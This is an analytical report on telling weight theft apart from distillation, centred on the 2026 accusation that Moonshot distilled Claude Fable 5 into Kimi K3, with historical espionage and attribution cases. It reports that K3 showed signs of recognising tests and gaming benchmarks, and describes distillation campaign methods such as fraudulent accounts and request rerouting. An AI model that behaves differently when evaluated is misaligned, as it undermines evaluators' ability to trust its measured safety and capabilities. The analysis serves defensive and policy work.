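An earlier case combined technical and secret evidence more successfully. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The dust couldn't show whether spies had helped. Around the same time, American codebreakers in the Venona project were decrypting wartime Soviet intelligence cables. One summarised a classified scientific paper, which the FBI traced to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. The cables revealed a leak but couldn't show what had gone into the Soviet bomb, and the government didn't want to expose the codebreaking in court. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.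 Decades later, Soviet scientists acknowledged that their first bomb had copied the American design. Fuchs was easier to find than the W-88 leaker because the cable summarised one paper with a known author, whereas many organisations held the W-88 data.

### What carries over to AI weights

The biggest difference is that investigators who obtain a rival's weight file can compare it with the original number by number. American designers had the complete W-88 design but never had a Chinese warhead to compare with it. Until investigators obtain the rival's file, their evidence is much like the evidence in the W-88 case. A jump in the rival's test scores is like the Chinese explosions, and an informant's list of file names is like the volunteer's document.

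The Cox Committee acknowledged that China would find it technically very challenging to build an exact replica of the W-88. Stolen weights are ready to run, so a rival that has them is much more likely to use them than a country that had the W-88 design would be to use it. But if the rival uses the stolen model only for research, the model's contribution may be as hard to measure as that of the W-88 secrets.

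Developers probably keep their weights in fewer places than the Pentagon and its contractors kept W-88 documents, and they are more likely to have access records. But they shouldn't assume they know where every copy is. The designers' panel overlooked technical documents that had carried the W-88 information to other organisations. A developer could similarly forget a compressed copy made for testing or a copy at a cloud provider, and then investigate only the engineers named in its main access log.

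A rival's intelligence service could also send a volunteer with a genuine fragment of the weights. The fragment would match the developer's weights whatever the volunteer's motives, but the service could choose one from a version that only a few employees had handled, to divert suspicion from the service's real source. The developer should therefore check for other copies and other versions before it suspects those employees.

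## What did the 2026 dispute over Kimi K3 show?

In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, but not of stealing Fable's weights. The public evidence makes it likely that Moonshot trained on answers from some Claude models. The evidence that Fable 5 was one of them is much weaker, and hardly any evidence points to weight theft. The dispute is still a useful test because officials based their claims on undisclosed information, but anyone could query the model.

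The officials used the language of theft, which made their charge easy to misread. Kratsios wrote of distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". But Kratsios praised legitimate distillation in the same statement. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that distinguishing between the two kinds of distillation could let the administration act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models.

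| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic reports that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies have distilled Claude |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5, which is then unavailable for part of the month |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 through its website and paid service |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights; China's Commerce Ministry replies to the accusation |
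| 8 September | Three American security agencies publish an advisory on Chinese distillation |

### What officials claimed and how they might know

Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot distilled Fable while developing K3. According to NDTV, he added that the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which let it switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government had learned this. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, also points out that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

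Kratsios's information might have come from an employee, an intercept, or Anthropic's own account records. Account records can show a stream of similar questions moving to a cloud provider as soon as Anthropic bans the accounts sending it. An analyst could infer from this that the sender has a switching platform, but the records can't show the platform itself or which of the sender's models were trained on the answers. So either somebody had access to information from inside Moonshot, or the most specific parts of the accusation were inferences. If Kratsios was relying on Anthropic's records, the government and Anthropic count as a single source.

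Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that Chinese companies found stealing intellectual property could face sanctions. He also mentioned "watermarks" without explaining what they were. If he meant marks that Anthropic adds to Claude's answers, they would point to distillation. If he meant something that exists only in Claude's weights, it would point to theft. He may also have been using the word loosely to describe K3 calling itself Claude. Without an explanation, his claim is weak evidence for or against theft.

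The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the 8 September advisory, AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. A White House memo had made a more general accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

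The agencies dated Moonshot's campaign to at least mid-2025. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train K3 and data from GPT-4o to train its earlier model K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, using millions of queries. Neither article says how many of those queries went to Fable 5 or when Moonshot made them, which is what an outsider would most need to know.

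The agencies also said that the Chinese companies opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through cloud providers and through third-party services that strip out identifying data, and bought access from "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that when a developer blocked one route, the requests automatically moved to another. These methods all query a running model, and none of them would give Moonshot a copy of the model's weights.

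The advisory from three agencies agrees with what Kratsios had claimed seven weeks earlier. But the agencies work for the same government as Kratsios and could have been drawing on the same information, so an analyst shouldn't count the advisory as a second source without knowing more. It does show that the agencies were willing to name particular models. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence of state direction.

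The agencies' silence about weights is also weak evidence against a theft. Officials who could describe how Moonshot routed requests internally might well have heard about a stolen model too, and they were willing to accuse the company in public. They might still have kept a theft secret to protect a source. OpenAI went further in its own complaint that year and said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems.

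### Anthropic's account records

The best public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is older than both K3 and Fable 5. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of harvesting Claude's answers. The three companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Moonshot's share was 3.4 million exchanges, about a fifth of the total. According to Bouchard, who writes about AI research, they targeted multi-step reasoning with tools, operating a computer, and interpreting images.

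Anthropic tied the accounts to Moonshot partly through request metadata, the technical information sent with each question. Some of it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic could collect this evidence as the questions arrived, so it didn't have to guess how Moonshot had trained its finished model from a resemblance between two models' answers.

The evidence still has weaknesses. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and holds the records, and no independent examiner has published a check of them. Metadata can mislead, because a reseller may pass on requests from many customers, and someone could in principle imitate an engineer's profile. But it would be strange to imitate several senior engineers over millions of exchanges, and the simplest explanation is that Moonshot's people sent the questions.

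The number of exchanges is a weaker guide to how much Moonshot gained than it seems. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly makes a student model worse, so working out how to use the answers is itself a research problem. Moonshot might have made the three million exchanges central to its next model or discarded most of them.

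The February report establishes Moonshot's past practice. It can't show that Moonshot did the same with Fable 5, which didn't exist when it was published, but it makes any later resemblance between K3 and Claude weaker evidence of stolen weights.

### A model that calls itself Claude

Soon after K3's release, users noticed that it sometimes claimed to be Claude. One user whom thezvi quotes put the rate at 1 in 10. The first careful tests suggest that the rate varied.

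On 17 July, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, asked K3 who it was, with no other instructions. In ten tries, K3 said it was Kimi six times and Claude four times. With so few tries, the true rate of Claude answers could have been from about 17% to 69%. None of the study's six other models claimed another model's identity when asked the same way. One of them, GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, gave its own name all ten times.

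The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran a larger test at about the same time. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* recounts that he used a Qwen model and a GPT model as controls and that neither claimed to be Claude in 48 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. K3 did claim to be Claude, but mostly in response to one wording of the question. A figure such as "40%" or "1 in 10" therefore depends mainly on how the tester worded the question.

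The wrong name was more unusual in K3 than in these controls, but wrong names in general are common. *Some models don't identify with their official name* put 56 questions about identity to each of 102 models and found that 38 identified as something else. Some of the controls are also older than K3, and the web now contains far more of Claude's writing than it did when the developers of those older models collected training text. A newer model could therefore pick up the name without anyone having deliberately distilled Claude.

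A commenter on the LessWrong study also raised a good objection to the distillation theory: Moonshot could have replaced "Claude" with "Kimi" in its training data. A company that goes to such lengths to hide its requests would presumably think of that. But a search for one word across millions of conversations can easily miss cases, and K3 seems to have retained traces that replacing the name wouldn't remove.

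Greenblatt found one of those traces by writing the opening words of K3's answer himself and letting K3 continue. K3 then produced labels like "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Anthropic uses to tell its model versions apart. Claude models don't use these labels when they talk about themselves, but the labels appear in customers' software logs of exchanges with Claude and in a good deal of public code. So the labels probably reached K3 through its training text, whether Moonshot harvested that text itself or collected it from the web. They are evidence against a stolen copy, since a copy of Claude should describe itself as Claude does.

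The labels also point to Opus 4.5, while Kratsios's accusation concerns Fable 5, which came out long after Opus 4.5's release in November 2025. Moonshot had allegedly been harvesting answers from Claude since mid-2025, so K3 might call itself Claude even if nobody at Moonshot had ever used Fable. The behavior therefore supports the general accusation that Moonshot harvested Claude's answers, but not the specific accusation about Fable.

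It also doesn't follow that Claude was K3's main teacher. Early open models often claimed to be ChatGPT, and developers now train their models not to do so. Among the makers that K3's written reasoning said it shouldn't claim, OpenAI appeared three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may therefore have trained K3 not to call itself ChatGPT but neglected to do the same for Claude, which could hide a larger contribution from OpenAI's models. Greenblatt thought that K3 talked about its values like Claude but that its reasoning was closer in style to OpenAI's. The similarity in reasoning fits OpenAI's complaint that Moonshot had extracted hidden reasoning from its models.

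The evidence from other habits is mixed. In the LessWrong study's tests of honesty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers. K3 did so in 11%, and GPT-5.2 never did. Sonnet used no em-dashes in these tests, whereas 95% of K3's answers and 92% of GPT-5.2's contained them. Telling K3 that it was Claude hardly changed these rates. A lightly altered copy of Sonnet should have sounded much more like Sonnet, but nobody had accused Moonshot of copying Sonnet, and the study didn't compare K3 with Fable 5. The phrases were also chosen by hand, and the study describes this part of the work as exploratory.

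Jan Betley, another researcher, reported that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability that the AI investment bubble will burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic. This resemblance may be subtler, and it is harder to explain by stray mentions of Claude's name on the web. But a student model could learn the bias from Claude's answers, so it doesn't help distinguish distillation from theft of the weights.

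By 20 July, K3 answered "Kimi" ten times out of ten on the same test, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers overall. If it had still been calling itself Claude 40% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would have been only 0.6%. The study suggests that Moonshot changed something on its servers. Any company would fix an embarrassing fault, so such a change isn't evidence of guilt, but anyone who started testing four days after the release would have missed the effect. Testers need to record a suspect model's answers in the first days after release and save the exact wording of their questions.

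### Was there time to use Fable 5?

The most popular defence of Moonshot was that it had too little time to distil Fable. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked on X, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). He was counting from Fable's return on 1 July to K3's launch, which he gave as 15 July. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, before it could have distilled Fable.

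China's Commerce Ministry made the same argument in its reply of 27 July, which CSET notes was the Chinese government's first direct response. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, translates the reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry called the accusation baseless, complaining that the Americans had no evidence and had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the two releases. It also claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models. It didn't address whether Moonshot had had access to Fable.

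Kratsios had claimed only that Moonshot used Fable in developing K3. Xian's joke is a good argument against the stronger claim that Moonshot trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. Developers train a large model on huge amounts of text for months and then refine it on much smaller sets of chosen examples. A few weeks might be enough to add Fable's answers at that second stage. Xian also counted from too late a date, since Fable first came out 37 days before K3 and was available for part of June.

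A rough calculation shows that the training itself needn't have taken long. Suppose Moonshot had collected a million answers from Fable, each 2,000 tokens long, for a total of 2 billion tokens. K3 uses roughly 100 billion of its weights on any one token, and training takes about six calculations per weight for each token:

6 × (100 billion) × (2 billion) = 1.2 × 10²¹ calculations

A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in about 50 minutes. Real training would be less efficient and would probably go over the answers more than once, but it would still take only hours or days.

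Collecting a million answers in two weeks would mean about 71,000 a day. A network of 24,000 accounts, the size of the one Anthropic described in February, could do that with three questions per account per day. Moonshot would have needed its network ready when Fable appeared. This seems feasible, since the agencies report in their September advisory that MiniMax, another of the accused companies, redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

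Finding out in time whether Fable's answers improved K3 would have been harder, for the reasons Lambert gives. A company that had been distilling Claude for a year would already have solved some of those problems. It could also have had K3 write several answers to a question, used Fable to pick the best one, and trained K3 on that. This requires far less text from Fable than training on Fable's own answers, and a developer can do it late in training.

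So the timing leaves open whether Moonshot used Fable at all. The anonymous claim about April or May doesn't change this even if it's true, because developers often keep training a model after they start testing it. Anthropic could address the doubt most directly with records showing that accounts linked to Moonshot queried Fable in June or early July. Those records would prove that Moonshot had the opportunity, but not that it used Fable's answers to train K3.

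According to Shen, several experts objected that distilling a model's output isn't theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in that output. They may be right about the law, but their argument doesn't bear on whether Moonshot did the distilling.

### What K3's scores add

K3's test scores do little to show whether Moonshot used distillation. Moonshot conceded that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, K3 mostly beat the next models down, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that an outside index combining several tests put K3 within three points of Fable. One would expect distillation to produce a strong model slightly worse than Fable, but one would expect the same from a good company that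 is a few months behind.

Some of Moonshot's defenders pointed out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index lay on the existing Chinese trend. That is a reasonable argument against a sudden, secret gain such as stolen weights, but a poor one against distillation. If the agencies are right that Chinese companies have distilled American models since late 2024, the trend already includes the benefit, and a model on the trend may owe as much to distillation as its predecessors did.

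K3's scores may also overstate how well it does in ordinary use, because it may behave differently when it is being tested. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested whether K3 refuses dangerous biological requests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes seven ways in which K3 showed awareness of being tested, such as reasoning about what a grader would check when it had no sign that there was a grader.

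Estimates of how much distillation contributed are guesses. Gavin Leech, whom thezvi quotes, attributed 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distilling Claude, without measuring it. He assigned 3 of those 15 points to imitating Claude's outputs and 12 to using frontier models to grade Moonshot's own training data or choose among K3's answers. He attributed more of the gains to tuning K3 for the tests (25%) and to cheating on them (20%). His breakdown illustrates that "distillation" can mean several things, most of which would leave little of Claude's style in K3.

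Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, didn't think K3's performance could be dismissed as the result of distillation. OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling its models, so Ball had no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot. He compared K3's performance on programming tasks with that of the best public models of early 2026.

K3's weakness at hacking deserves slightly more weight. A model built from Fable's stolen weights would have Fable's hacking skill, but one trained on Fable's outputs could lack it because Fable refuses hacking requests. One researcher who found K3 surprisingly weak on his own security tests thought Moonshot might have suppressed the ability on purpose. Another suggested that Moonshot had left hacking material out of the training data. Unless Moonshot did suppress the ability, its absence makes K3 look less like a copy of Fable.

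### What K3's weights could show

Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, and they now appear to be public. A thief would have had good reason not to publish them, because Anthropic can compare them with the weights of every model it has trained, including unreleased ones.

K3's design also makes a direct copy less likely, because it has several features that Moonshot developed itself, including its method of connecting layers. Anthropic keeps Fable's design secret, so outsiders can't rule out that the two are similar, but a thief who had only renamed Fable would have had no reason to use Moonshot's methods. A thief could still have moved parts of a stolen model into a new design, which some weight-level tests can detect.

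Anthropic doesn't appear to have reported a match. Suppose that if K3 descended from Claude's weights, Anthropic would have a 70% chance of finding out and announcing it within a few months. Its silence would lower the odds of theft from 1:50 to about 1:170, or from 2% to 0.6%. The 70% is a guess, and it should be lower if the government might have asked Anthropic to keep quiet. But Anthropic had already publicly accused Moonshot of distillation, and a theft it could prove would have been a far more serious charge.

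Outsiders can do less, but they can compare K3 with published models to see whether it has an open ancestor, and repeat the identity tests on their own machines, where Moonshot can't change the answers. According to Clark, Britain's AI Security Institute planned to test K3's hacking skills once the weights were public. Those tests would better measure the weakness described above, but they wouldn't identify K3's ancestors.

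No test of K3's weights could rule out that Moonshot has a stolen copy of Fable on a private server and trained K3 on its outputs. But if Anthropic's account records show that Moonshot's accounts sent Fable large numbers of questions in June and July, that would strengthen the distillation charge. It would also weaken the case for theft, because a company with its own copy of Fable would have had little reason to keep using fraudulent accounts to query Anthropic's copy.

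## When is the evidence enough to warn the developer or tell the public?

A government can reasonably warn a developer in private even when theft is quite unlikely, because a false alarm mostly wastes the security team's time. It should be nearly certain before it publicly accuses a named company, because a mistake would do far more harm.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the rival has stolen weights. Let B be the net benefit of acting if it has, and C the cost of acting if it hasn't. On average, acting does more good than harm when

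p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + B) > C, so the government should act when

p > C / (C + B)

In this invented example, B and C are measured in weeks of work by the developer's security team. A private warning about a theft that never happened wastes one week, so C = 1. If there was a theft, the warning may let the developer close the leak before it loses its next model too, so B = 50. The threshold for warning the developer is C/(B + C) = 1/51, or about a 2% probability of theft.

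For a public accusation, suppose C is 45 and B is only 5. C covers the harm to an innocent company, retaliation by its government and the accuser's lost credibility. B is low because the discreet warning has already produced most of the benefit and even a correct accusation may expose the source. The threshold is then 45/50, or 90%.

The 17% suspicion from the earlier example therefore justifies the warning but not the accusation. On average the warning gains 0.17 × 50 − 0.83 × 1, or about 7.7 units, while the accusation loses about 36.5.

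These harms and benefits are guesses, as was the 17%. But changing the inputs behind the 17% one at a time gave probabilities from 5% to 71%, all between the two thresholds. Analysts who disagree about the probability within that range can still agree to warn the developer and not to accuse the rival.

B can also be negative. Even a true accusation might do more harm than good if it made an intelligence service lose its only source inside the rival. The accusation would then be unjustified, however likely it was to be true.

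If a service sent out many warnings that just met the 2% threshold, about 49 in 50 would be false alarms, and the developer would soon stop taking them seriously. C includes that loss of attention, and if it raised C from 1 to 5, the threshold would rise to about 9%. The service can limit this loss by attaching a rough probability to each warning, so that the developer doesn't treat a one-in-six suspicion as a confirmed theft.

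C also depends on how the developer responds. Searching logs does little harm, but suspending an engineer may ruin an innocent person's career. A 17% chance that a rival has the weights implies a much lower chance that any particular engineer took them, so it can't justify a suspension.

### What a developer can do with each kind of evidence

A report that names a model version and gives a date is probably the most useful thing an intelligence service can pass on. Suppose a developer has 30 saved versions of its models and a year of access logs. It then has 30 × 365 = 10,950 combinations of version and day to examine. If one in a thousand contains an odd but innocent transfer, such as an engineer's unannounced backup, a complete search will turn up about 11 false leads. If a source saw the files of one named version at the rival on 3 June, and the developer finished training that version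 on 20 May, the copy must have left within those two weeks. The developer then has about 14 combinations to check and will probably find no false leads.

A report that a rival "has an American model" is too vague for the developer to know where to look. The developer can still take easy precautions, such as reducing the number of people who can read the weights and keeping logs it would otherwise delete. The logs are especially important because a more precise report may arrive six months later and be useless without them.

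Technical details of an intrusion, such as the address of a server the hackers use, are easier to act on. The developer can check whether its own machines ever contacted the address, so it doesn't have to trust the source. Contact would suggest that the hackers got in, but not that they copied any weights.

An intelligence service usually has no source to protect when its evidence is a behavioral match, so it can give the developer its prompts, the suspect model's answers and the dates. The developer can then rerun the test, including on unreleased versions of its own model. If one version matches best, the developer knows which logs to search first. A jump in the rival's capabilities is much less useful to the developer, which sees the same published scores as everyone else and can't tell from them which version to investigate.

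If the service has a weight file or a fragment of one, it needs the developer's help with the decisive comparison, so asking for that help also warns the developer.

Even a warning without a file can help test whether a theft occurred, because the developer's reply changes the probability. Suppose a log search would find an unexplained copy in 60% of thefts and in 5% of cases without theft. If the probability of theft was 17% before the search, finding a copy would raise it to about 71%, and finding none would lower it to about 8%. So the service should normally warn the developer before anyone considers a public accusation, and the developer should report what it finds.

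### How a service removes the source from a warning

Before passing on a report, an officer has to ask what the rival could work out if it obtained the warning. The report might, for example, come from a storage engineer at the rival company.

| In the original report | In the warning | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The source is a storage engineer | "A source" | A way to judge whether the source would recognise a weight file |
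| He saw the files on the night of 3 June | "By the end of June" | A short search period, which grows from 14 days to 41 |
| The folder held 1.1 terabytes | Nothing | A clue to which compressed copy left, and from which machines |
| The folder had the version name "heron-3" | The version name | Nothing |

Suppose 200 of the rival's employees know about the stolen model, 11 of them can open that server, and two were on duty on 3 June. If the rival obtained a warning with the exact date, it would have two suspects. The vaguer wording would leave it with many more. Whether to include the version name is the hardest choice, because the name may also narrow down the suspects, but without it the developer would have to search the logs of all 30 versions.

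American agencies often write the releasable text as a separate passage, called a tearline, that an officer can hand over without the rest of the report. A good tearline keeps the details that the developer can check against its own records and drops those that only describe the source. But readers need those dropped details to judge whether the source is a witness or is repeating gossip. The agency can partly make up for this by stating whether the source saw the files himself and how likely it thinks the theft is. It can also let one of the developer's employees who has a security clearance read the full report, or put the developer's questions to the source.

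If an insider copied the weights, a warning that circulates through the security department may also reach that insider, who can then delete evidence. The service should first warn two or three people who couldn't have made the copy. Organisations that exchange warnings about hacking often use a colour label to show who may see each one. Red limits the warning to the people in the conversation, and clear means anyone may see it.

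A service can also avoid mentioning its source by suggesting that the developer run an output test on the rival's new model. This protects the source well, but somebody has to record that the service suggested the test. Otherwise an official may later think the developer became suspicious on its own.

### What the White House promised to share

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios issued a memo on distillation, known as NSTM-4, to the heads of federal agencies. The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* reproduces its four commitments. The administration would share information with American AI companies about foreign attempts at industrial-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". It would also help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

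This promise could be useful, because a developer that knows the tactics and the actors can look for them among its customers. But the promise concerns people who query a model. None of the four commitments specifically obliges an agency to tell a developer that a rival may have its weights.

The memo was a policy statement, not a binding regulation, and The Next Web noted that it came with no sanctions. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* reports that the security association asked for more details about the White House's work with industry and got no reply. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) thought the plans reasonable but compared them to the past 20 years of ineffective measures against Chinese intellectual property theft.

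In June, the White House issued a broader order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on the order on 8 June, so the 120 days ended by early October. Under the order, the partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. Both could apply to stolen weights, but the agencies don't have to share anything. The order also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security.

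The main follow-up that the public can see is the September advisory from three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It carries the "clear" label. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs it tells developers to look for:

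- accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way
- sudden changes in a customer's identifying data

The agencies don't explain in the advisory how they learned any of this, but the warning is still useful because a developer can look for the same signs in its own records. What the agencies have told individual companies privately about distillation or weights isn't public.

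Developers also find it hard to warn each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information shouldn't raise antitrust problems, and the article recommends a similar statement for AI. Until the authorities issue one, a government that wants several developers to know about a theft may have to tell them itself.

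### What happened when the FBI blamed North Korea

A public accusation depends much more than a private warning on what outsiders can check, because the public can't search a developer's logs or question an informant. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures illustrates this.

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole confidential files from Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers. They also threatened cinemas. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives three reasons. The malware shared code and methods with earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the Sony malware.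 The tools also resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea. The FBI said it withheld other evidence to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

All three grounds depended on earlier attributions to North Korea. The evidence would have looked the same if those attributions were wrong or if somebody had copied North Korea's known methods. TheWrap's *3 Reasons Security Experts Are Unconvinced North Korea Was Behind Sony Hack* reports that Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argued at the time that if the United States knew what a North Korean attack looked like, another country might know too and imitate one.

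Some specialists backed the FBI, but many didn't. The security company Norse claimed that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible for orchestrating or starting the attack, according to *Experts* (2014). Norse couldn't have known this, since it had never seen the secret evidence. *Did the DPRK Hack Sony?* (2014), published on Columbia University's computer science site, was more careful. It called the public evidence "rather flimsy" and said the doubters might or might not be right.

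On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, tried to answer the critics. He revealed that the hackers had usually hidden their location but had sometimes "got sloppy" and connected from internet addresses that only North Korea used. He said his critics "don't have the facts that I have", the Los Angeles Times' *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack* (2015) reports. That was true, but it couldn't persuade anyone who didn't already trust him. The Christian Science Monitor's *After Comey's speech, critics still unconvinced by the FBI's Sony hack theories* found that the speech had changed few minds. Just Security remarked that the disclosure also alerted the hackers to their mistake, making them less likely to repeat it.

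Eleven days later, the New York Times published Sanger and Fackler (2015), *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say*. According to CNN's summary of the report, *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea for Sony* (2015), the NSA had broken into networks that North Korea's hackers used and planted its own malware there. The intelligence it collected helped persuade President Obama to blame North Korea. Intelligence officials wouldn't confirm the story, according to Dawn. If the story is right, the FBI had much better evidence than it had published, and press coverage revealed roughly how the Americans had obtained it a month after they accused North Korea.

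The story also suggests that good access doesn't guarantee a timely warning. The NSA saw signs of the attack but understood them only afterwards, according to CIO's *Inside North Korea's network, NSA saw signs of Sony attack*.

Outsiders got a detailed case only in September 2018, when prosecutors unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The Daily Beast's *Feds Nail North Korean Hackers Behind Sony and WannaCry Cyberattacks* puts the complaint at 177 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* summarises the evidence: linked email and social media accounts, aliases that the hackers used in several attacks, shared libraries of malware code, and internet addresses. For example, some of the accounts used in the Sony attack also sent emails to American defence contractors. These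 are accusations and not a court's findings, but they are far more specific than the 2014 statement.

During the investigation, before 2018, the FBI and prosecutors had also privately told victims how the hackers had targeted them.

The FBI now looks right about North Korea, but the doubters were reasonable to want more evidence than it had published. A government that accused an AI company of stealing weights based on an informant's account should expect similar doubts. An independent laboratory's comparison of both sets of weights would be far more persuasive, and it wouldn't expose a source unless a source had supplied the copy of the rival's weights.

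Outsiders can also find mistakes in specific claims. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they give. The dates may simply be wrong, but without the underlying reports, readers can't tell whether the evidence is poor too.

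### What a public accusation can cost

The Sony case shows how an accusation can endanger sources. The accuser publishes a conclusion, critics demand the evidence, and officials come under pressure to reveal a little more each time. Before making an accusation, a government should decide how much evidence it is willing to disclose and assume that this won't satisfy everyone.

The accused company's government may retaliate. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* favours sanctions but warns that China could restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has before. The United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths itself. Accusations can also coincide with diplomatic events, which makes them easier for the accused to dismiss even if they are true. The agencies published their September advisory weeks before a planned visit by China's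 president (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The Chinese embassy called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry.

A wrongly accused company could lose customers, investors and access to American chips. The legal standard for putting a company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it, is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". That standard requires far less than 90% confidence, so a government's legal authority to punish a company is weak evidence that the company is guilty. The company could try to clear itself by submitting its weights to an independent examiner, but it would have to trust the examiner with its most valuable property. Blocking sanctions would also raise hard questions for American businesses with products built on the company's open-weight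 models.

Publishing a test can destroy its value. If the developer reveals 40 questions on which its model makes rare mistakes, the rival can train its own model to answer them differently. A canary planted in the training data is even easier to spoil, because once a news article prints it, models unrelated to the theft may learn it too. The developer can limit the damage by publishing only some of the questions and keeping the rest for an independent examiner. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full list before the test, to prove later that it didn't change the questions to suit the result.

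### The case against keeping quiet

Keeping a suspected theft secret can also harm others. A hospital or bank that thinks only a few approved customers can use a powerful hacking model may delay security fixes that it would make at once if it knew about the theft. Other developers may use the same cloud provider or software that let the thief in. Allied governments may be about to buy services from the rival. A government that waits until it is 90% sure may leave all of them exposed for months, and it may never become that sure, since the best evidence is on the rival's servers.

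Officials whose job is to guard secrets may also overestimate the harm of revealing one, and no outsider can check a decision to stay silent. Just Security describes a bill that would require the government to assess who has attacked American models, list the attackers publicly and update the assessment every year. The bill is about distillation, but regular public findings about theft would also let Congress compare cases and notice when officials had applied different standards.

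Naming the thief might also deter the next theft, though probably not on its own. For two decades, governments have accused China of stealing commercial secrets, but the thefts have continued. An accusation may achieve more if the government also threatens specific sanctions and tells the company how to avoid them, as Just Security recommends.

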